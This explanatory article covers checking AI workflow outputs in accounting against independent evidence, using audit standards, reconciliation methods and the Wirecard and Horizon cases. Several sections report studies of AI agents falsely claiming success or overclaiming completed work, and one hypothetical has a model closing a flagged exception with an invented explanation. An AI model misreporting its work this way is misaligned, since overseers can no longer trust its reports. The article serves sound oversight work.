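# Independent verification of AI outputs in finance, legal work and operations

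## What a check on AI work has to establish

Independent verification of AI outputs means checking an AI system's work against evidence that the system did not produce and cannot change. Companies and law firms need it because they now use language models to run AI workflows as well as to answer questions. An AI workflow is a sequence of business steps in which a model reads documents, makes decisions, and writes text or changes records. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), for instance, describes a system whose agents (models that act through software tools) prepare journal entries, run depreciation, and resolve discrepancies between the goods a company received and its suppliers' invoices. Mistakes in such work end up in accounts, court filings or customer bookings, where other people take them for fact.

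### The output, the outcome and the report

In an invented example, a company's AI workflow processes 10,000 supplier invoices a month and gets 400 of them wrong before any check. One of the invoices is from a packaging supplier, which bills $4,800 for 400 cartons at $12 each. The intended result is that the ledger shows, once, what the company owes for the cartons that arrived, and that the company pays that amount.

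The output is the entry the model writes, which records $4,800 of packaging costs and $4,800 owed to the supplier. The outcome is what is true afterwards in the ledger and in the supplier's bank account. The report is the model's message about its work, such as "posted". People easily confuse the three because they match when the work goes well. In the cases below they differ, and all 400 cartons arrived unless otherwise noted.

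| What happened | Output | Outcome | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month had closed, so the ledger software refused a faultless entry. The report reads "posted". | right | wrong | wrong |
| The model wrote $8,400. The software blocked the entry, a clerk typed in $4,800, and the report reads "blocked, sent to a clerk". | wrong | right | right |
| The entry went in, but the connection dropped before the confirmation came back. The report reads "posting failed". | right | right | wrong |
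| Only 350 cartons arrived, worth $4,200. The model entered $4,800, and the report reads "posted at $4,800". | wrong | wrong | right |

A reviewer who reads only the entry will approve the invoice that never reached the ledger. A reviewer who reads only the report will approve both that invoice and the short delivery, and may post the invoice affected by the dropped connection a second time.

People who test AI agents also distinguish between what an agent reports and what it has done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome of a flight-booking task as whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of the agent's closing message. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with an agent that confirms a quiet-room request on a hotel booking but leaves the request field empty.

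Such misreports are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls them "false success" and identifies them by comparing the agent's statement with the software's final state. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, they made up 75.8% of failures among systems that signal completion explicitly, and rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Most of the incomplete runs (59% to 96%, depending on the model) ended in a report that claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

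An agent can misreport its work by inferring too much from real test results. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged its changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", although it had put the work on a different code branch from the one the requested change drew on.

Summaries of figures have a similar weakness. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts, asked each for journal entries and a balance sheet, and then ran each model's entries through a fixed ledger program. DeepSeek Chat's entries produced the correct balance sheet in 47.3% of cases, but the model's own balance sheet was correct in only 6.7%. Three other models showed gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. All six are older than today's best models, which may well add up better. Even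 so, a company loses nothing by having software compute the totals from the entries.

*MCAIR* (2026) defines the comparison formally with two yes-or-no values. φ_exec is 1 if the log of the agent's actions supports the view that it completed the task as required, and φ_report is 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies completion. The report is faithful when φ_exec = φ_report, so an honest "I could not post this" counts as faithful. This is a low standard for a business. If the instruction was only to post the invoice, a report that it was posted is faithful in the short-delivery case in the table, even though the company overpays by $600.

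### Four questions

A check on the outcome has to answer four questions: did it happen, is it complete, is it correct, and was it allowed? Auditors have long asked the first three. The PCAOB oversees auditors of US-listed companies, and its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, sorts the claims made in a set of accounts into categories. These include occurrence (the recorded transactions took place), completeness (everything that belongs in the accounts is there) and valuation (the amounts are appropriate). Auditors call these claims assertions. Here, a claim is one checkable statement that must be true if the company reached the intended result.

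Checking that recorded transactions happened and checking that the record is complete require working in opposite directions. If an AI workflow posts an invoice for cartons twice after a timeout, the second entry records a purchase that never took place. A checker can find it by starting from the ledger and looking for a delivery behind each entry. If the workflow skips the invoice altogether, there is no ledger entry to test, so the checker must start from a record outside the ledger, such as the warehouse's delivery notes, and look for an entry for each delivery.

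Correctness means that the amount, account, supplier and month are right. The entry for the short delivery is incorrect because its amount is $600 too high, even though the purchase was real and was recorded.

A check also has to establish that the action was permitted. If the company's rules require a manager's approval above $4,000, an unapproved entry for $4,800 breaks them even if it is genuine and accurate to the cent. Checking permission also catches changes that nobody requested. Engineers at Salesforce say they would verify a refund by looking in the billing system instead of rereading the chat, and would check there for unwanted changes as well as the refund.

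### How reliable AI accounting work is now

The most detailed public measurement is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026), from Mercor, which supplies expert-made data to AI developers, and Ramp, which makes finance software. It sets 160 tasks in 10 simulated companies, each frozen at month-end close, when a company finishes its books for the month. Forty-two accounting experts wrote and solved the tasks and broke each answer into pass-or-fail criteria, an average of 13.7 per task. The model receives a short request and must find the evidence itself in accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs.

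The best of nine models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria but fully solved only 9.5% of the tasks on a single try. On data entry, the category that includes posting supplier bills, it met 58.6% of the criteria. Each model attempted each task eight times, and no model solved more than 2.6% of the tasks (about four) in all eight runs. For 58% of the tasks, no model produced a full solution in any run.

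The score that matters to an accounts department is the chance that an agent succeeds every time, because an invoice workflow runs thousands of times a month. That chance falls quickly with repetition. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds three times in four has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row.

*Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) attributes 53 of 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models to flawed reasoning, which better document search would not fix. The sample is small, and a language model classified the failures, using categories the team developed with accountants. In the typical reasoning failure, the model finds the right documents, often calculates the right intermediate figure, and then applies the wrong basis or authority. In one run, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report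 as a donor's written authorization and released $15,000 of restricted funds. The arithmetic can be correct in such a case, because the error is about what the organization was allowed to do.

The 56.4% is not an error rate for ordinary bookkeeping. The team began with 599 candidate tasks, on which leading models scored consistently high, and kept the simulated companies that were hardest for three of those models. The benchmark also leaves out tax, audit, consolidation, work in several currencies or legal entities, and external reporting. It doesn't test whether a model stops to ask when it should, which accountants do constantly. These choices affect the figure in different directions, and their net effect can't be calculated from the published numbers.

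Scores have since risen. By November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%. It is hard to tell how much of the rise is progress, because Mercor had also cut the set to 100 tasks and changed how it averages runs. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still reports that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

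*The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark*, from the accounting software vendor DualEntry, reports better results than APEX-Accounting. In its October 2026 round, the same model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 91.1% of 101 tasks, and 86.1% in all three runs. Differences in the tasks explain much of the gap. A typical DualEntry reconciliation gives the model the bank balance ($8,200), the ledger balance ($9,700) and the item that explains the difference (a $1,500 deposit in transit). In APEX-Accounting, the model would have to discover that the deposit exists. DualEntry's scoring is also more lenient. Except on multiple-choice questions, an answer passes with a score of 0.8 out of 1, and a task counts as passed if the model passes it in two of three runs. The model's entries remain drafts, so the benchmark measures outputs, not what would have happened in a live ledger. DualEntry warns that a pass does not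 prove every accounting detail is right. Its pass rate is a fair guide to performance on short, fully specified requests, which some invoice work resembles.

An AI's low scores on hard tasks do not show that people would do better. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, gave simplified APEX-Accounting tasks to 12 licensed accountants, who averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. Barton, who works at Mercor, cautions that the tasks rewarded what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and that the accountants had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company. Even allowing for these limits, the result removes one argument for checking AI work, that the AI is worse than the person it replaces. A better argument is that even competent workers make mistakes they don't notice, which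 is why companies reconciled and audited people's work before AI.

Models also fail many tasks outside accounting. Microsoft tested 12 models on 507 business tasks, scoring each model by the records it left in the system. The best, GPT-5.4, which is now several releases old, completed 65.36% of tasks on a single try, but the share it completed every time in twenty tries was only 25.25%. On Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks that Mercor lists beside its own, the top score is 27.4%.

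### The kinds of check, and how a check goes wrong

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same events, item by item and in total, and explaining every difference. The invented company might compare its ledger with the packaging supplier's statement of account. Agreement between two records is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can force a match and because both records can lack the same item. Benchek and colleagues describe a run in which Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, reconciled a law firm's ledger of costs advanced for clients with the general ledger. Both showed $0.00, and the model concluded that the accounts needed no dollar adjustment. But $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees belonged in that account. The firm had booked them as an ordinary expense, so they were missing from both records.

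A policy engine is software that applies written rules to stated facts and always returns the same decision for the same facts. If a rule requires a manager's approval for invoices above $4,000, the engine rejects any $4,800 invoice without it. A compliance test reviews a past period using a procedure planned in advance, such as checking whether each of a quarter's invoices above $4,000 has a manager's approval.

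A checker, whether a program, a second model or a person, can accept wrong work (a false pass) or flag correct work (a false alarm). Overall accuracy does not distinguish between these errors. If 400 of 10,000 invoices contain errors, a checker that approves every invoice without looking is 96% accurate but finds none of the errors.

The judge model that grades APEX-Accounting was tested against the majority verdict of three human experts on each of 1,687 criteria. It accepted 28 of the 867 answers that the experts had failed (3.2%) and rejected 21 of the 820 that they had passed (2.6%). At those rates, a check on the invented company's invoices would miss about 13 of the 400 wrong ones and flag about 246 of the 9,600 correct ones. Staff would face about 633 exceptions, the items that a check flags and someone must resolve, and nearly four in ten would be correct invoices.

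Companies should not expect a false-pass rate that low on live invoices, because accountants had written the expected answer, often to the dollar, into the criteria that the judge applied. Nobody has written answers for next month's 10,000 invoices, so a checker has to work them out from purchase orders, delivery notes and bank statements.

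## Stating the intended result and choosing independent evidence

To check next month's invoices, the company has to decide what a correct result is and which records would reveal an incorrect one. A person, rather than the model, writes the claims that finished work must satisfy. For each claim, that person names a record that would look different if the claim were false, then traces where the record came from. The company chooses a method of comparison and decides who may stop the work only after these steps. A team that starts with the method will tend to test whatever data is easiest to get, which in an AI workflow is often data the model produced.

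### Writing the claims

Someone other than the model should write the claims before the workflow runs. Anyone who writes them afterwards has seen the entry and can easily settle for claims that it meets. If the model writes them, any error in how it interprets the task will also appear in the claims.

In the short delivery, only 350 of the 400 cartons arrived. A model that treats the task as recording invoices would write "the entry equals the invoice total", and its $4,800 entry would pass. The finance controller knows that the company pays for what it receives, so she would write "the entry equals the cartons delivered times the agreed price". By that test, the same entry fails because it is $600 too high.

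Writing separate claims for 10,000 invoices is impractical, so the controller writes one set for each class of invoice, and software fills in the quantities and prices. A badly worded claim then affects every invoice in the class, so it is worth testing the set on old invoices first, including a few the company knows it got wrong.

Each claim should also define failure, as auditors do when they test a control. Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish regulator's version of the international standard on audit evidence, they identify the conditions that indicate someone performed the control and those that indicate a departure from it. This step is easy to skip in software. If the warehouse has no delivery record for an invoice, a program that only looks for mismatches will find none and approve the payment, so the controller has to write down that a missing record counts as a failure.

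The reviewer also has to decide how large a difference to accept. In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) proposed changes to three of its standards, one of which covers testing a figure against an estimate of what it should be. According to a summary by its Australian counterpart, the AUASB (2026), auditors would need an expectation precise enough to detect a misstatement, and a limit on the difference they may accept without investigating. The same requirements would suit invoice checks. A margin of $1,000 would let the short delivery through. Even a margin of $50, applied to 10,000 invoices a month, could let through $500,000 in monthly errors if they were all in the same direction. Because the expected total is quantity times price, the check needs no margin beyond rounding.

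### Finding a record that could disagree

A record can test a claim only if it would look different when the claim is false. Let *a* be the chance that the record agrees with the claim if the claim is true, and *b* the chance that it agrees if the claim is false. The ratio *a/b* measures how strongly agreement supports the claim, and a ratio of 1 means that agreement gives no support.

Suppose that all 400 wrong invoices have the wrong quantity and that *a* is 99%. If the company compares each ledger entry with the quantity that the model extracted from the invoice, *b* may be 99% too, because the entry came from that quantity. The check then approves 9,504 correct invoices and 396 wrong ones, so 4% of the approved invoices are wrong, the same share as before the check. If the company instead compares the entries with the warehouse's own count, *b* might fall to 5%. The check then approves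 the same 9,504 correct invoices but only 20 wrong ones, about 0.2% of those approved.

The records agree more often under the worthless check (99.0%) than under the other (95.2%), so a manager who chose between them by match rate would choose the wrong one.

Different claims need different records. To find debts missing from the ledger, the Irish standard suggests checking later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and delivery reports with no matching invoice. It also warns auditors against treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another, since proof that stock exists does not show what it is worth.

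Some claims have no record to check them against. Whether a printed carton counts as packaging or marketing may be a matter of judgment, in which case a person has to decide. In other cases, the company has never kept the record it needs. If the warehouse signs for deliveries without counting the cartons, no software can establish how many arrived, and the company has to start counting them.

### Tracing where the record came from

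A record with the right title may still contain the model's mistakes, so the company should ask whether the model wrote, extracted or summarised any part of it. A model can write a delivery record to clear a mismatch. It can extract figures from a scanned delivery note into a database, where they look like the warehouse's own data. Its summary of an email thread can leave out the message about missing cartons. Problems are harder to spot when the model chooses which documents the checker sees, because those documents can all be genuine even if the one that matters is missing.

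The same review should cover permissions. If the workflow can edit a record, even one it has never changed, that record is weaker evidence than one the workflow cannot edit, because the checker must first establish that the record is unaltered.

US auditors now have to do similar tracing when a company gives them electronic files that came from outside, such as bank statements. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor must understand where such a file came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must also test either whether the company modified the file or the controls over its handling. The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). A company can check its own workflow for modified files by downloading a sample of statements directly from the bank, through a login the workflow does not have, and comparing them with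 the copies on file.

### Choosing the method and who may stop the work

Auditors have a short list of methods, and each supports some claims better than others. Recalculation shows only that the arithmetic is right. Inspecting a document can show that a manager approved a payment. External confirmation, a written reply directly from a third party, can show what a supplier believes the company owes. In reperformance, the auditor independently repeats a procedure, such as matching an invoice to the order and the delivery.

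Inquiry means asking people who should know, and the PCAOB does not accept it as sufficient evidence on its own. Asking the model whether it posted the invoice is a form of inquiry, and it is unreliable because agents often report success after failing. To check claims about the state of a system, the company can use a postcondition, which is a test of that state after the action.

A check on quantity and price can run before the bank receives the payment instruction, while a check against the bank statement can only find an overpayment afterwards, when the company has to ask for its money back. Someone must have the authority to hold a payment, and the company has to decide what happens if that person is away. Holding the payment is the safer default, although paying late also has costs. The workflow itself should have no permission to edit the claims, close an exception or release a payment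 that a check has stopped.

### Four lines of independence

In these steps, a check's independence depends on four things: who wrote the specification (the set of claims), where the evidence comes from, how the checker reasons, and who controls the verdict. A check that is independent in three of these ways can still let the $600 overpayment through.

Suppose the model drafts the claims to be checked, but the rest of the process is sound. A fixed program gets the invoice directly from the supplier, and the controller can stop the payment. The program correctly finds that the entry matches the invoice, but the company still pays for 50 cartons it never received, because none of the model's claims covered delivery.

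When the same program checks the controller's own claims, it will catch the error if it has the warehouse's count. But if it reads a delivery record that the model filled in from the invoice, it compares 400 with 400 and misses the error. This failure is hard to notice in use because the claims are sensible, the program works and the figures match.

The company might instead give the original handwritten delivery note to a second copy of the model. Both copies may read a smudged 350 as 400. A model from another developer may do better, but it can make the same error.

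Finally, the claims, evidence and reasoning can all be sound and the checker can flag the $600, but the flag may then go back to the workflow to resolve. The model writes "supplier will credit the difference next month", closes the exception and pays. In this case, the log at least contains the correct finding, so someone who reads it later can recover the money.

### How auditors rank evidence

Auditors have general rules about which evidence to prefer. The PCAOB gives four, and the Irish version of ISA 500 has close equivalents:

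- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. An outsider is less likely to share the company's mistakes or to gain from hiding them.
- Information from the company's own systems is more reliable when the controls over it work. The PCAOB extends this to electronic files that the company received from outside.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives indirectly, because fewer people have had the chance to alter or misunderstand it.
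- Original documents are more reliable than copies, scans and other conversions, which are only as good as the controls over the conversion.

ISA 500 adds that written evidence is more reliable than spoken evidence. For example, it treats minutes written at the time of a meeting as more reliable than someone's later spoken account of it.

These pairwise comparisons do not settle whether a scan of an outsider's document is more reliable than an original from inside the company. IAASA also notes exceptions, such as when an independent source does not know the facts or an expert lacks objectivity. Under the PCAOB's standard, more evidence of the same poor type cannot compensate for its weakness, so ten summaries by one model cannot replace the document they summarise.

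A company must adapt the preference for outside sources before applying it to AI, because an auditor mainly worries about the company's management, whereas a company checking its own workflow worries about the model. Suppose the model copied a supplier's invoice. A warehouse worker's count is better evidence of the number of cartons delivered than the invoice, even though the count is internal, because the model had no part in it.

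The rule about copies also applies when a model turns a scanned invoice into database fields. The model is converting a document, so the fields are no more reliable than the controls over that conversion. The checker should start from the scan or, better, from the file the supplier sent.

Under proposed revisions to the international standard, auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, rather than only consider them as they do now, according to the AUASB's summary. The proposed attributes of reliability are accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility, and auditors would judge which of these matter in a given case. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) is open for comment until December 15, 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target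 for the final text. The board wants at least 18 months between approval and the effective date, so the change would take effect in 2029 at the earliest.

### Six claims about one payment

For the short delivery, the correct result is a single payment of $4,200, which is still large enough to need a manager's approval. The controller might write these six claims:

| Claim | Evidence | How the evidence could be contaminated |
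|---|---|---|
| The company pays only for cartons that arrived. | The warehouse's count at delivery | The model fills in the delivery record from the invoice, or a worker copies the quantity from the order without counting. |
| The price is the agreed one. | The purchase order as the buyer issued it | The workflow can edit orders and changes the price to clear a mismatch. |
| The ledger shows the debt once. | The supplier's statement of account, sent directly to the checker | The workflow receives the statement first and drops lines that it cannot match. |
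| The money goes to the supplier's own bank account. | Bank details that a buyer confirmed by phone, using a number already on file | The buyer calls a number printed on the invoice, which a fraudster may have supplied. |
| A manager approved the payment beforehand. | The approval system's log | The workflow can approve under the manager's login, or the manager saw only the model's summary. |
| The bank paid $4,200 once. | The bank's own statement | The checker uses the payment file that the company sent, which shows the instruction and not the payment. |

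The first row matters most. Suppose the purchase order is for 400 cartons at $12 each, and the model copies 400 into the delivery record. The supplier's statement shows $4,800, because the supplier believes it shipped the full order. The manager approves that amount and the bank pays it. Five records support the payment, and three of them are from different organisations or departments, but none contains an independent count of what arrived. The supplier's statement falls under ISA 500's exception for sources that lack knowledge, because the supplier can't know what the warehouse received.

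Auditors ordinarily get more assurance from consistent evidence from different sources than from the same items considered individually. This holds only if the sources' information about the disputed fact has separate origins. Before counting how many records agree, the controller should trace each record's figure back to where someone first established it. In this case, every record's figure except the warehouse's traces back to the order or the invoice.

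The six checks don't have to take the same effort. Software can compare quantities, prices and payments on all 10,000 invoices, while a buyer only has to phone a supplier when the supplier is new or its bank details change.

### Wirecard's bank confirmations

A bank can independently verify a company's balance, but a confirmation that appears to come from the bank may be false. Wirecard, a German payments company, reported €1.9 billion of cash in trustee accounts, supposedly at two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and Bank of the Philippine Islands. On June 18, 2020, it announced that its auditor, EY, could not obtain sufficient evidence that the money existed. It also said there were signs that the trustee or its banks had provided false balance confirmations to deceive the auditor. Both banks then said that Wirecard was not a client and that documents suggesting otherwise were false. On June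 22, Wirecard's management board said that the balances probably did not exist.

In theory, a bank confirmation meets most of the auditors' preferences because it is a written document from a knowledgeable outsider. But its value depends on how it reaches the auditor, and both the PCAOB and ISA 500 define a confirmation as a written response sent directly to the auditor. A forged letter, or a genuine one from a trustee who does not hold the money, can look just as convincing in the file. The route matters even more because the PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents.

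A company can create the same weakness if its AI workflow emails suppliers to confirm their balances and files the replies. Even if nobody intends to deceive, the workflow chooses the address, words the question and interprets the answer. The checker should send the request to an address the company already holds and receive the reply directly.

### Horizon's shortfalls

Britain's Post Office introduced Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system into its branches in 2000. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes how it worked. Horizon recorded a branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The subpostmaster who ran the branch declared how much cash was there. If the declared cash was less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office required the subpostmaster to make up the difference, and it prosecuted some subpostmasters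 for theft, fraud or false accounting.

This looks like a reconciliation, and one side was independent because someone could count the cash in the branch. The other side was Horizon's own calculation. A difference between the two showed that at least one was wrong, but not which. The Post Office treated it as proof that money was missing.

Mr Justice Fraser examined the system in the High Court case *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6)* (2019), and his findings became the factual basis of the appeals. He found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, 22 of them with evidence of lasting effects. A branch could also appear to balance when it actually had a loss or a gain, according to a 2010 note about a bug then affecting about 40 branches.

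The transaction records also didn't reliably show who had made an entry, because Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and an inserted transaction would look like the subpostmaster's own. Fujitsu held better evidence in its audit data, which recorded every keystroke in the branch. Obtaining that data took time and money, and the Post Office used management reports instead. Fraser accepted that nobody needed to consult the audit data for every correction, but he could think of no sensible reason not to consult it in a dispute over a branch's accounts.

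Subpostmasters could not dispute a figure through Horizon itself. They had to call a helpline, and the Post Office treated the shortfalls they challenged as undisputed debts. The Post Office also investigated and prosecuted subpostmasters, so it decided the outcome until a case reached court.

The Post Office then used the outcomes of those cases as evidence for the system. In an internal report of August 2010, its head of product and branch accounting cited the record of prosecutions to support the view that the subpostmasters were guilty and Horizon was sound. But the prosecutions had relied on Horizon's figures. In one of them, the Post Office accepted Hughie Thomas's guilty plea to false accounting on the basis that he agreed Horizon was working perfectly. A conviction obtained on those terms could provide no evidence beyond Horizon's own figures.

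The Court of Appeal (2021) quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it in *Hamilton*. Payne (2025) reported in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* that a public inquiry later found that the Post Office's bosses should have known Horizon was faulty.

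## Reconciling AI entries with source records

The Post Office compared two totals for each branch and treated any shortfall as a debt. In a full reconciliation, a company first decides which items and dates to compare. It then compares the totals, matches the individual items behind them and investigates any remaining differences. The reconciliation is complete only when someone has explained every difference with evidence.

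### A bank reconciliation, step by step

Suppose the controller wants to check what the AI workflow recorded in June for the company's main bank account. Her source record is the account statement, which she downloads directly from the bank.

The controller first defines the population, the complete set of items on each side. In this case, that means every movement in the account from June 1 to June 30, plus anything still open from May. A fixed query should select the ledger entries, because a model could leave out the ones that don't fit. The query should also cover suspense accounts, where bookkeepers park items they cannot yet classify, or the check would miss payments recorded there. She works from a copy of the ledger taken at a set time, so that any corrections the workflow posts during the check don't change the entries she is comparing.

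The cut-off date determines which month an item belongs to. The ledger records a payment when the company sends it, but the bank records it when the money leaves the account, so a payment sent on June 30 may first appear on July's statement. Similarly, goods that arrive on June 30 are normally a June purchase even if the supplier dates its invoice July 2, and a workflow that uses the invoice date will record them in July.

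Next come the control totals, which are the number of items on each side and their sum. For a bank account, the controller compares the two closing balances after adjusting each one for items that only the other side has recorded:

| | Bank statement | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Closing balance on June 30 | $212,600 | $209,560 |
| Customer deposit that reached the bank on July 1 | +$6,300 | |
| Payments sent on June 30 that left the bank in July | −$9,400 | |
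| Bank fee not yet in the ledger | | −$60 |
| Adjusted balance | $209,500 | $209,500 |

The adjusted balances agree. Disagreement would have proved that something was wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that the entries are right, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the 400 wrong invoices are each off by $600 and are as likely to be too high as too low. Ignoring direction, the errors add up to $240,000, but the ledger total will typically be off by only about $12,000 ($600 × √400).

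In the third step, a program matches ledger entries to lines on the bank statement. Two items match if they share a key (an identifier that appears on both sides, such as a payment reference), have the same amount to the cent, and have dates that are close enough. The date tolerance should run in only one direction, because a bank cannot pay out money before the company sends the instruction. A window of zero to five business days after the ledger date is therefore tighter than five days either way and misses no additional valid matches.

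The program may use each item only once. When one payment covers several invoices, the program should take the grouping from the list the company fixed before paying. If it instead searches for invoices that happen to add up to the payment, it will often find the wrong ones.

A matching key, such as a payment reference, is useful only if the workflow cannot choose it after seeing the bank statement. If the model can copy the bank's reference into any entry, a shared reference shows only that the model paired the two items. The payment software should therefore assign the reference when the payment goes out.

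The controller has to classify any items left unmatched. A ledger payment that isn't on the bank statement may still be in transit or may never have been made. A bank payment with no ledger entry may be one the workflow skipped, or it may be fraud. If both records have the same reference but different amounts, someone has to check the payment instruction and the invoice to see which amount is right.

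The label "payment in transit" explains an unmatched item only if the payment appears on July's statement, where the controller can check for it. If the payment is still missing two weeks later, she needs another explanation. Many false entries survive reconciliation because a reviewer accepts this kind of label and never looks at the next statement.

### When the totals agree and the entries are wrong

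The bank reconciliation above could miss two errors that offset each other. Suppose the company paid a cleaning contractor $5,400 in June, but the workflow swapped two digits and recorded $4,500. It also recorded a $900 courier payment that never took place. The ledger and the bank both show total payments of $5,400.

These errors can still cost the company money. The contractor's account shows $900 outstanding, which the company may pay a second time. If the company owes the courier money, the ledger understates that debt by $900.

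The invented payment hid a $900 difference that would have given the controller a clue to its cause. Swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so accountants look for swapped digits when a difference is divisible by nine.

| Test | Does it find the errors? |
|---|---|
| Debits equal credits in every entry | No. Each wrong entry balances. |
| Total payments | No. Both sides show $5,400. |
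| Number of payments | Yes. The bank made one payment and the ledger has two. |
| Matching by amount, with any combination allowed | No. The program pairs $4,500 + $900 with the bank's $5,400. |
| Matching one to one, by reference and amount | Yes. The $4,500 entry has the wrong amount, and the $900 entry has no bank line. |

The first test, whether an entry's debits equal its credits, is the weakest. Double-entry bookkeeping requires this of every entry, and accounting software normally rejects an entry that doesn't balance, so anything that reaches the ledger has already passed.

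Counting the payments works here, but it would fail if the workflow had added the $900 to another real payment instead of creating a false one. The count and the total would then both agree with the source records, and only the one-to-one match would reveal the two ledger entries with wrong amounts.

A matching program can flag an invented $900 entry whether it came from a model, a clerk or a fraudster. Reconciling two sets of records is also a standard defence against fraud. *The Fabricator*, Australian government guidance, lists it as a countermeasure, along with processes for finding duplicate records and claims.

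A bank reconciliation cannot show whether the company charged a payment to the right account. If the workflow had recorded the cleaning bill as marketing, all five tests would still pass. Models seem to make this kind of error more often than they get amounts wrong. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tested models on writing complete journal entries for crypto-asset transactions under each organization's own rules. On the best of three attempts, the asset quantities were right every time and the amounts 97.8% of the time. But the best model produced a fully correct answer within three attempts for only 56.78% of the tasks. Most of the remaining errors were wrong accounts and missing lines, which comparing cash totals cannot reveal.

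### Tracing in both directions

A company that cannot match every item may check only some of them. The errors it can find depend on whether it selects those items from the AI entries or from the source records.

Suppose the workflow skips 60 of the month's 10,000 invoices and posts another 40 twice. The ledger then contains 9,980 entries (10,000 − 60 + 40). The count is only 20 short, although the workflow mishandled 100 invoices.

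Suppose an AI system is given 10,000 invoices to enter in a ledger, but skips 60 and enters 40 twice, leaving 9,980 entries. A checker who traces each entry back to its invoice can find the 40 duplicates if she crosses off each invoice as she uses it. Otherwise, both entries match the same genuine invoice and both pass. She can't find the 60 skipped invoices this way, even if she tests every entry, because they aren't in the ledger.

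A checker who starts from the invoices will find the 60 the workflow skipped but may miss all 40 duplicates, because each of those invoices has an entry and the checker has no reason to look for a second one.

Matching all ledger entries one-to-one with all source records checks both directions at once, because it shows any unmatched items on either side. If the company uses samples instead, it needs one from the ledger and another from the source records, because a larger sample from one side cannot make up for having none from the other.

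The list of source records must also be complete. If the workflow compiles the list of invoices from the company's email, any invoice it overlooks will be missing from both the list and the ledger. The mail server's message log is a better starting point, but the checker has to start from the deliveries to find invoices that suppliers never sent.

The same weakness affected the law firm in APEX-Accounting, where both records lacked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees. According to Benchek and colleagues, the model had retrieved the lawyers' bills but never opened the document with instructions on how to treat them. Starting from the bills and checking where each one belonged would have exposed the error.

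### The three-way match

Companies usually check purchases with a three-way match, which compares the order, the record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice. In the short delivery, the order and the invoice agree on quantity and price, and only the warehouse's count shows that 50 cartons are missing. The company can pay $4,200 and dispute the other $600, or hold the whole payment until the supplier corrects the invoice.

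A program that matches each invoice separately can still overpay. Suppose that the company wrongly paid for 400 cartons in June, and that the missing 50 arrive in July with a new invoice for $600. The July invoice matches the July delivery perfectly. If the company pays it, it will have paid for 450 cartons and received 400. The program therefore has to keep running totals for each line of each order and apply two rules:

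- The total quantity billed must not exceed the total quantity received.
- The total quantity received must not exceed the quantity ordered.

The July invoice breaks the first rule, because the supplier has now billed for 450 cartons. The same rules catch an invoice that a supplier sends twice under different numbers, which a search for repeated invoice numbers would miss.

The match works less well for services, because there is often nothing to count. When contract lawyers work for a month, the nearest thing to a delivery record is a manager's statement that they did the work, which is only as reliable as the manager's knowledge of what they did.

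The procedure starts when an invoice arrives, so it misses deliveries that nobody has billed for. At the end of each month, someone has to list the deliveries without invoices and record what the company owes for them.

The match also depends on orders and delivery records that the workflow cannot edit.

### Why free matching proves little

Companies now use AI to do the matching itself. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* describes one agent that clears open items in the general ledger according to matching rules and another that matches invoices between companies in the same group. A match is weaker evidence when the agent was free to try many combinations.

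Suppose the ledger contains 30 unpaid invoices totalling $300,000, and the bank statement shows a payment that nobody can identify. The agent may combine any of the invoices to explain it. Each invoice is either in the combination or out of it, so there are 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.07 billion. Their totals all lie between zero and $300,000, a range that contains 30 million possible amounts in cents. On average, then, about 36 different combinations add up to any given amount:

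1,073,741,824 ÷ 30,000,000 ≈ 35.8

At most one of them is the true explanation. The agent will almost always find a match, whether or not the invoices are related to the payment. The chance of agreement when the claim is false (*b*, as used earlier) is therefore close to 1, so the match gives the claim almost no support.

Limiting each match to at most three invoices reduces the number of possible combinations to 4,525 (30 single invoices, 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three). Spread over 30 million possible amounts, these combinations produce a chance match for about one payment in 6,600.

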